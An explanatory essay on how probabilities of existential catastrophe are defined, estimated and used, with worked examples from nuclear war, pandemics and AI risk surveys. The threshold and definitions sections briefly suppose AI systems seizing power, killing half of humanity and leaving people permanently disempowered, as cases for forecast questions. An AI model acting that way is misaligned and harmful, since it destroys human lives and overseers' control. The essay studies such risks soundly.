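# Probability Estimates of Existential Catastrophe and Their Use in Prediction, Prioritisation and Coordination

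## Three uses of a probability of existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. Researchers have estimated the probability of such events from asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), among other hazards. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 such estimates, covering 13 hazards. Governments also want these estimates. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024), writing for the research organisation RAND, produced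 the assessment.

People use a probability of existential catastrophe for three purposes: to predict the catastrophe, to decide which preventive work to do first, and to get groups with different views to act together. A number that is good enough for one purpose may be too rough for another.

### Existential and global catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Nick Bostrom's older definition names premature extinction separately, but the two definitions are nearly equivalent, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent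 control of the world. People would survive in both cases, but humanity would lose most of its potential.

Permanence is hard to define. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because a free future remains possible. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Greaves leaves "large" open, but suggests that 90% or 50% would both be reasonable.

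A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that humanity may survive and recover from. Surveys often set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for distinguishing global from existential catastrophe. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% might rebuild and human history might then continue for a very long time.

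Not everybody draws the line in the same place. Congress limited "existential risk" to outcomes that result in human extinction, as Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, records, so a permanent dictatorship would not count under the Act. Nor does an existential catastrophe have to begin with a sudden disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes the case in which people lose meaningful control of their future through gradual institutional change. If $E$ is an existential outcome and $C$ is a specified sudden catastrophe, the total probability has two parts:

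$$P(E) = P(E \text{ and } C) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

Somebody who estimates only the part that passes through a sudden catastrophe has a lower bound on the total.

### Frequencies and credences

"Probability" has two main meanings in this field. One is frequency, the proportion of cases in which something happens. *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of a Hear This Idea podcast interview, gives the example of an unfamiliar slot machine. Somebody who pulls the lever 1,000 times and wins 200 times concludes that the chance of a win is about 20%. The probability of human extinction cannot be estimated this way because extinction has not happened, and if it had, nobody would be left to record it.

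Records of other events only partly help in estimating the probability of existential catastrophe. Scientists can use past asteroid impacts to estimate how often large asteroids arrive, but no recorded impact has ended humanity, so someone still has to judge how likely an impact of a given size would be to do so. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, make the same point about supervolcanoes and nuclear near misses, where estimating the chance of extinction from recorded events always involves some subjective judgement.

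A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, expressed as a probability. One common definition uses bets. If 20 cents is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is 20%. You can also have a credence when there is no series of trials from which to measure a frequency. For example, a digit of π that nobody has yet calculated is already either even or odd, but 50% is still a sensible credence that it is even.

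People who work with credences revise them by Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis $H$ and new evidence $D$,

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the credence before the evidence arrives, and $P(H \mid D)$ is the credence afterwards. A new aircraft that has never flown has no crash record, but an analyst can start from the crash rate of aircraft in general and then adjust for features it shares with other models, such as an unusual wing. With plenty of evidence, analysts who start from different priors should reach similar credences. Evidence about existential catastrophe is scarce, so two careful people can look at the same facts and still disagree widely. Beard and colleagues accept that this scarcity gives priors far more weight here than in most of science.

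Most estimates of existential catastrophe are at least partly credences. In the review by Beard and colleagues, 45% of the sources relied wholly or partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument, and these included every source on AI. Most of the others used historical data or models, but the final step still requires judgement, for the reason Rowe and Beard give.

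It is unclear what would make such an estimate accurate. A frequency is accurate if it matches the actual proportion, but a credence could be judged against at least two things, neither of which can be observed directly. Greaves distinguishes evidential probability, which is the degree to which the available evidence supports the claim, whether or not anyone has worked it out, from objective chance, which is a feature of the world itself. She suggests that President Kennedy's remark that the odds of all-out war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even" might correspond to an objective chance within a good theory of political behaviour.

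### The forms an estimate can take

A point estimate is a single probability. Rowe and Beard give the example, derived from work by the planetary scientist Clark Chapman, of a 1 in 10 million chance per year that an asteroid causes human extinction, or about 1 in 100,000 per century. Point estimates are easy to multiply and compare, but Rowe and Beard think that they cause overconfidence and that an erroneous figure can lead to worse decisions than no figure.

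Some estimates give an interval rather than a single number. In a 2013 model of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, the risk analyst Anthony Barrett and colleagues were 90% confident that the annual probability of such a war lay between 0.001% and 7%, a 7,000-fold range. (Only some nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes.) According to Rowe and Beard, policymakers and journalists tend to reduce an interval to one number by taking the middle or one of the ends. With a range this wide, that is close to arbitrary. The ordinary midpoint is about 3.5%, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.08%, some forty times lower. Other readers take a wide range to mean that nobody knows anything, and ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard reply that an upper bound of 7% a year is a reason for more attention, which seems right if the bound reflects evidence and not merely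 a very cautious modeller.

Calibrated words have fixed numerical meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for 66–100%, "very unlikely" for 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 0–1%. It judged climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C. The words discourage false precision, but they are coarse at the low end of the scale, where most estimates of existential catastrophe lie. For example, "very unlikely" covers both a 9% risk and a 0.1% risk.

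An ordinal ranking puts risks in order without showing how far apart they are. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the probability of extinction or an unrecovered collapse of civilisation within 100 years at 0.005% from nuclear war, 0.00013% from an asteroid impact and 0.0001% from a pandemic. A ranking would keep that order but omit that nuclear war is about 38 times as likely as an asteroid impact to cause such a catastrophe. It would also omit that an asteroid impact is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as a pandemic, so a small change in the estimates could reverse those two.

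One can also rank risks by their worst outcome and ignore probability. Rowe and Beard object that this can direct money to a terrible but very unlikely event, and that it cannot rank one cause of extinction above another, because all of them end equally badly.

### Prediction, prioritisation and coordination

The suitable form depends on the purpose. Rowe and Beard distinguish three purposes in their working paper for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

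In Rowe and Beard's scheme, prediction requires an accurate probability. An insurer setting a premium needs to know how probable a loss is, and knowing only that it is more probable than some other loss does not help much. They also put cost-benefit analysis in this category, since calculating an expected benefit requires a probability.

Prioritisation may only require ranking dangers by probability. A government choosing which of two dangers to work on first might only need to know which is more probable.

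Coordination needs a figure that enough of the parties will accept. This may be a bound. People who disagree about the probability of a pandemic might all agree that it is at least 1 in 10,000, which may be enough for them to agree that the matter is serious. The figure may also be a placeholder estimate, which people adopt provisionally so that other work can go on. Rowe and Beard's example comes from the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who took the annual chance of a pandemic from research on dangerous pathogens to be between 0.016% and 0.8% and assumed that each such pandemic had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives an annual probability of existential catastrophe between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the 1 in 10,000 figure a conservative guess. Rowe and Beard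 read it as a realistic lower bound, which the pair chose to argue that biosafety research gets too little attention.

An estimate that its author thinks is wrong can work better for coordination than one the author believes. Martin Hellman, who has written on the risks of nuclear deterrence, deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war because he expected more people to take the lower figure seriously. Understating it would be an error if the aim were prediction. Rowe and Beard also count raising awareness as coordination, and a single figure can do that, as when Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of more than 10% for AI killing all humans within a decade.

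### In context and out of context

Rowe and Beard draw a second distinction, which cuts across the three purposes. People use an estimate "in context" when it directly helps them assign resources against the risk. They use it "out of context" when it serves some other end, such as justifying further research or setting a discount rate.

Their main example of a discount rate comes from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern needed a pure discount rate, the rate at which an analysis reduces the weight of a benefit only because it comes later. One reason to use such a rate is that humanity may go extinct before the benefit arrives. If the chance of extinction is $r$ each year, a benefit $t$ years away keeps a weight of $(1-r)^t$. Stern used a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the century. Spread over 100 years, that is about 0.1%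 a year, so a benefit a century away would keep about 90% of its weight.

According to Rowe and Beard, Stern sought the highest discount rate he thought he could justify, because most of his audience wanted a higher one. His generous figure for extinction was therefore a concession to his critics. It was not a finding about the causes of extinction, or specific to climate change, although it appeared in a book on that subject. Anyone who took the 10% as a forecast and used it to set a budget for preventing extinction would be using it for a purpose Stern had not designed it for. Rowe and Beard recommend that authors state what each estimate is for.

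### Where cost-benefit analysis belongs

Cost-benefit analysis fits awkwardly into Rowe and Beard's scheme. They place it under prediction, which needs an accurate probability, and say that prioritisation needs only an ordering. But funders use cost-benefit analysis to set priorities among interventions.

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability $p$, that it would cause a loss $L$, and that a programme costing $c$ would remove a fraction $f$ of the probability. The expected benefit per unit of money is

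$$\frac{p \times f \times L}{c}$$

Ranking two risks by $p$ is enough if $f$, $L$ and $c$ are the same for both, but they seldom are. Suppose one risk has a probability of 2% and another 1%, with equal losses and equally expensive programmes. If the first programme removes a hundredth of its risk, the probability falls by 0.02 percentage points. If the second removes a quarter of its risk, the probability falls by 0.25 points, more than twelve times as much, even though that risk is less probable. The funder ultimately wants to rank programmes rather than risks, which usually requires numbers. Even a correct ranking of programmes doesn't establish whether the best one is worth its cost.

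Rough numbers may be enough for setting priorities. Rowe and Beard suggest treating quantified estimates as a general guide to risks that differ by orders of magnitude, and a twelvefold gap between two risks would still show which is larger despite considerable error. But in a 2020 review, Beard, Rowe and a co-author wrote that setting priorities and trading one risk off against another "require the quantification of risk". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that ranking the risks might be enough.

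Beard took another view in the interview with Hear This Idea, saying that whether the chance of a global catastrophe from nuclear war is 1 in 2,000 or 2 in 2,000 rarely affects a decision, and that what matters is how far people can reduce it. However, the size of the risk can affect how much a programme reduces it. If a programme removes a tenth of the risk whatever its size, doubling the risk doubles the number of percentage points by which the programme lowers it. Beard's advice works best when somebody can estimate the reduction directly, but people may be no better at judging a small change in a small probability than at judging the probability itself.

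## Defining the event, the deadline and the assumptions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that experts often make forecasts too vague to check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of a warning that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis, with no deadline and no definition of a crisis. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting doesn't help with forecasts of human extinction, but two people still need the same measure and deadline before they can disagree about the probability of extinction. They also need to agree on how much prevention to assume and which causes to count.

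### Severity

Seth Baum of GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in 2020 to the review by Beard and colleagues. The review had set the minimum severity of an existential catastrophe at the collapse of civilisation, while other studies set it at extinction. Baum pointed out that the probability of an existential catastrophe is always the probability that some event exceeds a minimum severity, so nobody can estimate it without choosing the minimum. For an initial event $A$, such as a nuclear war, with severity $S$ and a threshold $T$,

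$$P(\text{existential catastrophe from } A) = P(A) \times P(S \ge T \mid A)$$

The first factor depends on how wars start. The second depends on whether the survivors can grow food, keep order and rebuild, which is a different field of study. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10%, and that such a war has a 50% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance of killing everybody. The same beliefs then give a 5% chance of a global catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of extinction.

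Real forecasts vary just as much with the definition of the event. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions). In Wave 9 of the survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave 2%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

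Thresholds that mix deaths and money need particular care. LEAP's lower threshold treats $100 billion as equivalent to 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) called an outcome catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which implies $100,000 per death. They acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm might not be equivalent. A cyberattack that caused $150 billion in losses and no deaths would count as catastrophic on their scale.

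The 272 experts in that study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. LEAP's median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe only a 0.3% chance by 2030. These estimates are compatible because LEAP counts an event as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 800 million deaths.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreed with Baum but raised the further difficulty that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be normative, meaning that they express a judgement about what is good or bad as well as describing an event. Deaths can be counted, but whether the survivors have lost most of humanity's prospects depends partly on which prospects matter.

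Two forecasters who expect the same events could give different probabilities if they define existential catastrophe differently. Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, is the hardest case to classify. Some people would count any future in which AI systems hold most of the power. Others would not count it if the systems respected human wishes, or if people had deliberately chosen them as successors. Bostrom's definition, which *Extinction of the human species* repeats, refers to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". An AI that replaced humanity might count as such life, in which case human extinction would be an existential catastrophe only if the AI's future were much worse than the one it displaced.

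A purely numerical threshold avoids this argument but leaves gaps. A question that counts only extinction or a fall in the population to below 1 million would exclude a future in which AI systems seized power, killed half of humanity and kept the rest in powerless comfort. LEAP's threshold, which is the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, would include that case but not a takeover without mass death. It would also exclude some slow disasters. A famine that killed an extra 1% of people every year for twenty years would kill 18% without reaching 10% in any five of them. Question writers can ask about death and disempowerment separately or combine them in one question, as the research group AI Impacts does in its surveys of AI researchers. The combined question covers more of what people fear, but the answers don't show which outcome respondents had in mind.

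### Deadlines

Some estimates are annual and others cover a century, so comparing them requires a conversion. If the probability of a catastrophe is $p$ in every year, the chance of getting through one year without it is $1-p$ and the chance of getting through $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one catastrophe in that time is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

In a Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risks from AI, the median expert put the baseline risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year. Over a century this comes to $1 - 0.997^{100}$, or about 26%. Multiplying by 100 gives 30%, which is close. But the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% a year on the assumption that AI models had certain capabilities. Multiplying that by 100 gives an impossible 150%, while the same formula gives about 78%.

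The formula works only if the risk is the same every year, whatever happened in the years before. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used it for pandemics that kill at least 0.0118% of the world's population, about a million people today. They counted four in the past 100 years, which gives 4% a year and 33.5% a decade. They also counted 12 individual years in which a pandemic killed that many. Those years came in runs, because a pandemic often kills people for more than one year, so the formula doesn't work with 12% a year, which would give 72% a decade. Four is the right count for estimating the chance that a new pandemic will begin.

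Even then, the rate may have changed. Samotsvety thought better treatments and the lessons of COVID might have lowered it, but that people might now be less willing to accept restrictions, which would raise it.

The assumption of constant annual risk fails badly for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by four leading AI models. In September 2026, their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months and 12.3% by 2100. If the risk stayed at 0.01% a year, the total by 2100 would be only about 0.7%. Most of the forecast risk evidently comes from systems that do not exist yet, so an annual figure for 2027 is a poor guide to the risk over the century.

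When a forecaster is unsure of $p$, putting the average estimate into the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose you think the annual risk is either zero or 1%, with equal credence in each. The average is 0.5%, which the formula converts to 39% over a century. But the century's risk is zero in the first case and 63% in the second, so your credence in a catastrophe should be the average of those, about 32%. The formula's answer is higher because it holds $p$ at 0.5%, even though each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the annual risk is zero.

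### The mitigation baseline

The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how hard people try to prevent it. The mitigation baseline is the amount of preventive effort that an estimate assumes. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", in which people continue to mitigate a risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. They suspect that this assumption overstates most future risks, since it leaves out new technology and new policies. They add that economic development can make global systems more fragile, in which case the same effort would reduce risk less.

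A forecast can change the effort and so defeat itself. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 10% probability if nobody reacts to the forecast, and that each percentage point in the published figure prompts enough prevention to remove half a point of risk. A forecaster who publishes 10% brings the risk down to 5%, and so has published a figure twice too high. Publishing 5% leaves the risk at 7.5%. The only figure $f$ that is still correct after publication satisfies

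$$f = 10 - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

which gives about 6.7%. No real forecaster knows the public's response this precisely. It is easier to publish a conditional estimate, such as "10% if policy stays as it is", which remains correct however people respond. The price is that nobody can score it if policy changes.

Saeri and colleagues asked for estimates under two scenarios. In the first, business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding any mitigation specific to AI. According to MIT FutureTech, a research group that took part in the study, the question stated this assumption and the period, 2025 to 2030. In the second scenario, organisations and governments adopt "pragmatic mitigations". Five risks then had an estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, compared with 18 under business as usual, though all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

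Readers easily lose track of a baseline. The University of Queensland's (2026) announcement introduced the first set of results with "If no action is taken to reduce risk". This could mean "no further action", which is roughly what the experts assumed. Taken literally, it describes a world in which companies and governments abandon their existing precautions, for which the experts gave no estimate.

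A literal no-mitigation estimate makes sense for some hazards. An asteroid follows the same path whatever people do, unless they deflect it, so "no mitigation" means that nobody attempts a deflection and asteroids arrive at their natural rate. Climate change is less simple because people cause it, but scientists can still make separate estimates for different paths of future emissions.

AI has no natural rate of arrival, and it is often unclear which work counts as mitigation. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and worth selling. If developers stopped all such work, they would probably deploy far fewer systems, and the risk might fall. Forecasters who estimate the risk from AI "without mitigation" have to decide which parts of ordinary engineering to exclude, and they are unlikely to agree. Present practice at a stated date is a more usable baseline, though it quickly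 becomes outdated.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

A forecaster can also make an estimate conditional on some feature of the world, such as how fast a technology develops. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) contrasts the ordinary question of whether the Democrats will win the next election with the conditional question of how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

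LEAP's Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about an AI-related global catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
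|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk more than twelve times as high by 2030, and five times as high by both 2050 and 2100. Treated as one person's forecast, the medians in the rapid row imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules first. Those forecasters assumed future prevention in their answers, which Saeri and colleagues had told their experts not to do in the business-as-usual scenario.

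A law to slow AI down might cut the risk by less than four-fifths, despite the fivefold difference, because a world with rapid progress may also differ from a slow one in other ways, such as how fiercely companies and countries compete. If the competition is itself dangerous, some of the extra risk would remain after the law had slowed the technology.

"Slow" is also relative. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, argues that the lowest option should have been near-stagnation. It reproduces the panel's earlier description of slow progress, which includes AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.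 Either way, the 2% in the table is not an estimate for a world in which AI stops improving.

You can combine conditional forecasts into an overall one by multiplying each by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. The institute's survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. The survey answers were not probabilities of the scenarios, because somebody nearly certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" gave the same answer as somebody barely confident of it. After critics pointed this out, the institute reworded the result as a forecast of panellists' choices.

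### Catastrophes with several causes

Wave 9 also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial on their own. They disagreed partly about what will happen and partly about which disasters to call AI-related. AIRO asks more narrowly about catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause".

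The same problem arises without AI. According to Beard and colleagues, global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a collapse that spreads the damage around the world and a failure to mitigate it. For example, a pandemic could bring down the government of a nuclear-armed state, and somebody could then start a nuclear war with its weapons. If the probability of an existential catastrophe over a century is 2% from pandemics alone, 3% from nuclear war alone and 1% from this combined route, and at most one of these happens, the total is 6%.

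If the pandemic specialist and the nuclear specialist both include the combined route, they report 3% and 4%, and anyone who adds their figures gets 7%. If each leaves it to the other, they report 2% and 3%, and the sum is 5%. The general rule for two overlapping events is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

but the last term is usually the one that nobody has estimated.

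One way to avoid double counting is to assign each catastrophe to a single category. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, which compares past causes of mass death, has no separate category for genocides because its war figures already include many of them. Saeri and colleagues kept overlapping categories, so one cannot add up their 24 probabilities. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 18 risks at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be at least 85%. If they were largely the same events under different names, the chance could be little higher than the largest single probability.

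Double counting is an error only when someone adds the figures. A funder estimating the benefit of preventing pandemics should include the combined route, because stopping the pandemic would also stop the war that followed. This gives 3% in the invented example. A rule that assigned each catastrophe to its immediate cause would count the combined route only under war, making pandemic prevention look a third less valuable than it is.

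### One question rewritten for each use

People in AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The question doesn't specify how severe an outcome must be to count, by when it must happen, or what efforts to reduce the risk should be assumed. The best way to fill in these details depends on how the answer will be used.

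For prediction, one could ask:

> Given whatever prevention you expect, what is the probability that, by 31 December 2050, AI will be the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period?

The threshold is below extinction so that someone would be alive to check the answer. A forecaster could also answer the same question for 2030 and for much smaller losses. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses and may learn something about the larger risks from them.

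A funder choosing between programmes needs to know what each one would change:

> Compared with present policy, by how many percentage points would this programme, funded at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2036, reduce the probability that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future before 2100? The estimate should include every route to either outcome that the programme would block, whichever hazard does the final damage.

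This version is much harder to score, but it covers the outcomes the funder wants to prevent, and the funder can compare the estimate with one for a pandemic programme.

For coordination, a bound may be enough:

> If governments and AI companies add nothing to the safety measures in force on 1 January 2027, is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2100 at least 1%?

A yes-or-no question that asks only about extinction avoids the argument over what counts as disempowerment. People whose estimates are 2% and 40% can both answer yes, and so can someone whose estimate is very low because they expect good regulation to arrive in time.

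## Estimating from historical records and causal models

Researchers can estimate the probability of an asteroid catastrophe by counting past impacts and assuming that the future will resemble the past. A nuclear war or an AI takeover would be unprecedented, so they have to break it into steps and judge how likely each one is, which takes many more assumptions.

### Frequencies from a record

The simplest method divides the number of past events by the number of years in the record. According to Beard and colleagues, researchers have applied it to asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, solar storms and nuclear war. The method assumes that the rate is constant and that the record is complete.

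Both assumptions are reasonable for asteroids but fail for pandemics. David Manheim, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, notes that air travel, megacities and factory farms may have raised the risk above its historical rate.

Even estimates based on the geological record depend on interpretation. Existential risk researchers often cite Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, which many volcanologists consider pessimistic. For asteroids, the figure derived from Chapman's work was a 1 in 10 million chance of human extinction per year, while Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the chance of an extinction-level impact at about 1 in 100 million. The tenfold gap may come from different views of how large an asteroid would have to be to kill everyone.

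The method breaks down when the event has never happened. Hellman counts 66 years, starting in 1955, in which the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia had large nuclear arsenals and did not use them. Zero wars in 66 years gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. A Bayesian analyst can instead start by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $n$ years without a war, the average of the updated distribution is

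$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

For 66 years this is 1/68, or about 1.5% a year. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the analyst had started with an average of 1% a year, as though they had already seen 98 peaceful years, the same record would have given about 0.6%.

### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Small disasters are more common than large ones, so a record of small ones can help in estimating how often large ones occur. This requires an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they grow. A common choice is a power law. If $x_0$ is the smallest size in the record, the probability that an event reaches size $x$ is

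$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Under a power law with $\alpha = 1$, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a power law for deaths from biological warfare and terrorism, and Riley assumed one for solar flares.

Small errors in $\alpha$ greatly change the estimate over a long extrapolation. If an attack killing at least 1,000 people happens once a decade, an attack that kills 8 billion would happen about once in 28,000 years with an $\alpha$ of 0.5, and once in 80 million years with an $\alpha$ of 1. The choice of curve also affects the estimate. Bagus used an exponential distribution for influenza deaths, in which each additional million deaths reduces the probability by the same proportion. Very large events are then far rarer than under a power law, even if both curves fit the small events well.

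Love compared his own and Riley's estimates for a repeat of the great solar storm of 1859 and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

A large disaster may also have a different mechanism from a small one. Anthrax kills people exposed to its spores and hardly spreads from person to person, whereas a biological attack that killed everyone would presumably need a contagious agent. A curve fitted to past anthrax attacks is therefore weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

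### Chains of conditional probabilities

Analysts can also break an unprecedented event into steps, some of which have happened before. They multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step, given that all the earlier ones have occurred:

$$P(A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{n-1})$$

Martin Hellman published a model of this kind in 2008, covering only nuclear wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) explains the model for general readers.

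1. Something happens that could cause a crisis. Hellman counted three such events in 50 years: the US deployment of missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again in the 1980s, and US plans for missile defence in Eastern Europe. That gives 6% a year.
2. A crisis follows. Only the missiles in Turkey led to one, so the probability is one in three.
3. Somebody uses a nuclear weapon. Hellman put this at 10% to 50%.
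4. Full-scale nuclear war follows. He again used 10% to 50%.

The low end is $0.06 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0002$, or 0.02% a year, and the high end is 0.5% a year. At these rates, the probability of a war over a 78-year life is between about 1.5% and one in three.

The first two steps use historical counts, although one crisis out of three is very little data. The third relies on what participants in the 1962 crisis thought at the time. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds of war at about 1%. Hellman discounted this because Kennedy's advisers had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and had paid little attention to the possibility of Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. That is a good reason, but using 1% as the low end for step 3 would make the final range start at 0.002% a year, ten times lower.

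The range also combines the lowest value for step 3 with the lowest for step 4. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying ranges like this overstates the uncertainty, because several extreme values rarely occur together. If each of two independent quantities has a 10% chance of being near the bottom of its range, the chance that both are is 1%. However, errors in the estimates for Hellman's last two steps might not be independent, because somebody who underestimates leaders' willingness to use one nuclear weapon will probably also underestimate their willingness to use many.

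Hellman calls the result a lower bound because a nuclear war could also start elsewhere. Leaving out other causes lowers the estimate, but the result could still be too high if one of the four inputs were ten times too large. In the later chapter, Hellman put the risk from all causes at about 1% a year.

He used a constant rate there, though he accepted that the risk varies greatly. He thought the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk over the 66 years. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the danger to the world playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and once a year since. An annual average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular year.

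### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

In 2014 and 2015, researchers on opposite sides of a dispute used the same simple causal chain to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory-made influenza, and their estimates differed by a factor of millions.

The virologist Ron Fouchier modified H5N1 bird flu to study how it spreads between ferrets. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) called for a halt to such work. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection starts a pandemic, then considered how many people such a pandemic would kill. Their corrected estimate, published in a 2015 erratum, is that a year of this work in one laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of killing between 20 million and 1.6 billion people.

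In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) challenged the assumptions behind these estimates and made his own. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the field, reports his result as one pandemic every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. The estimates he challenged put the annual chance at 0.01% to 0.1%, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years, so his differs from them by a factor of 3.3 million to 33 million.

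Both probabilities in the chain contributed to the gap. Klotz (2015), in *Combined Public Comments May 2015*, quotes Fouchier's figure of less than one laboratory infection in a million years. Dividing the published results gives the other inputs below.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in one laboratory | 1 in 500 years | 1 in 1 million years | 2,000 |
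| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | 5% to 60% | 0.003% | 1,700 to 20,000 |

The split is approximate because Fouchier gave the million years as a limit.

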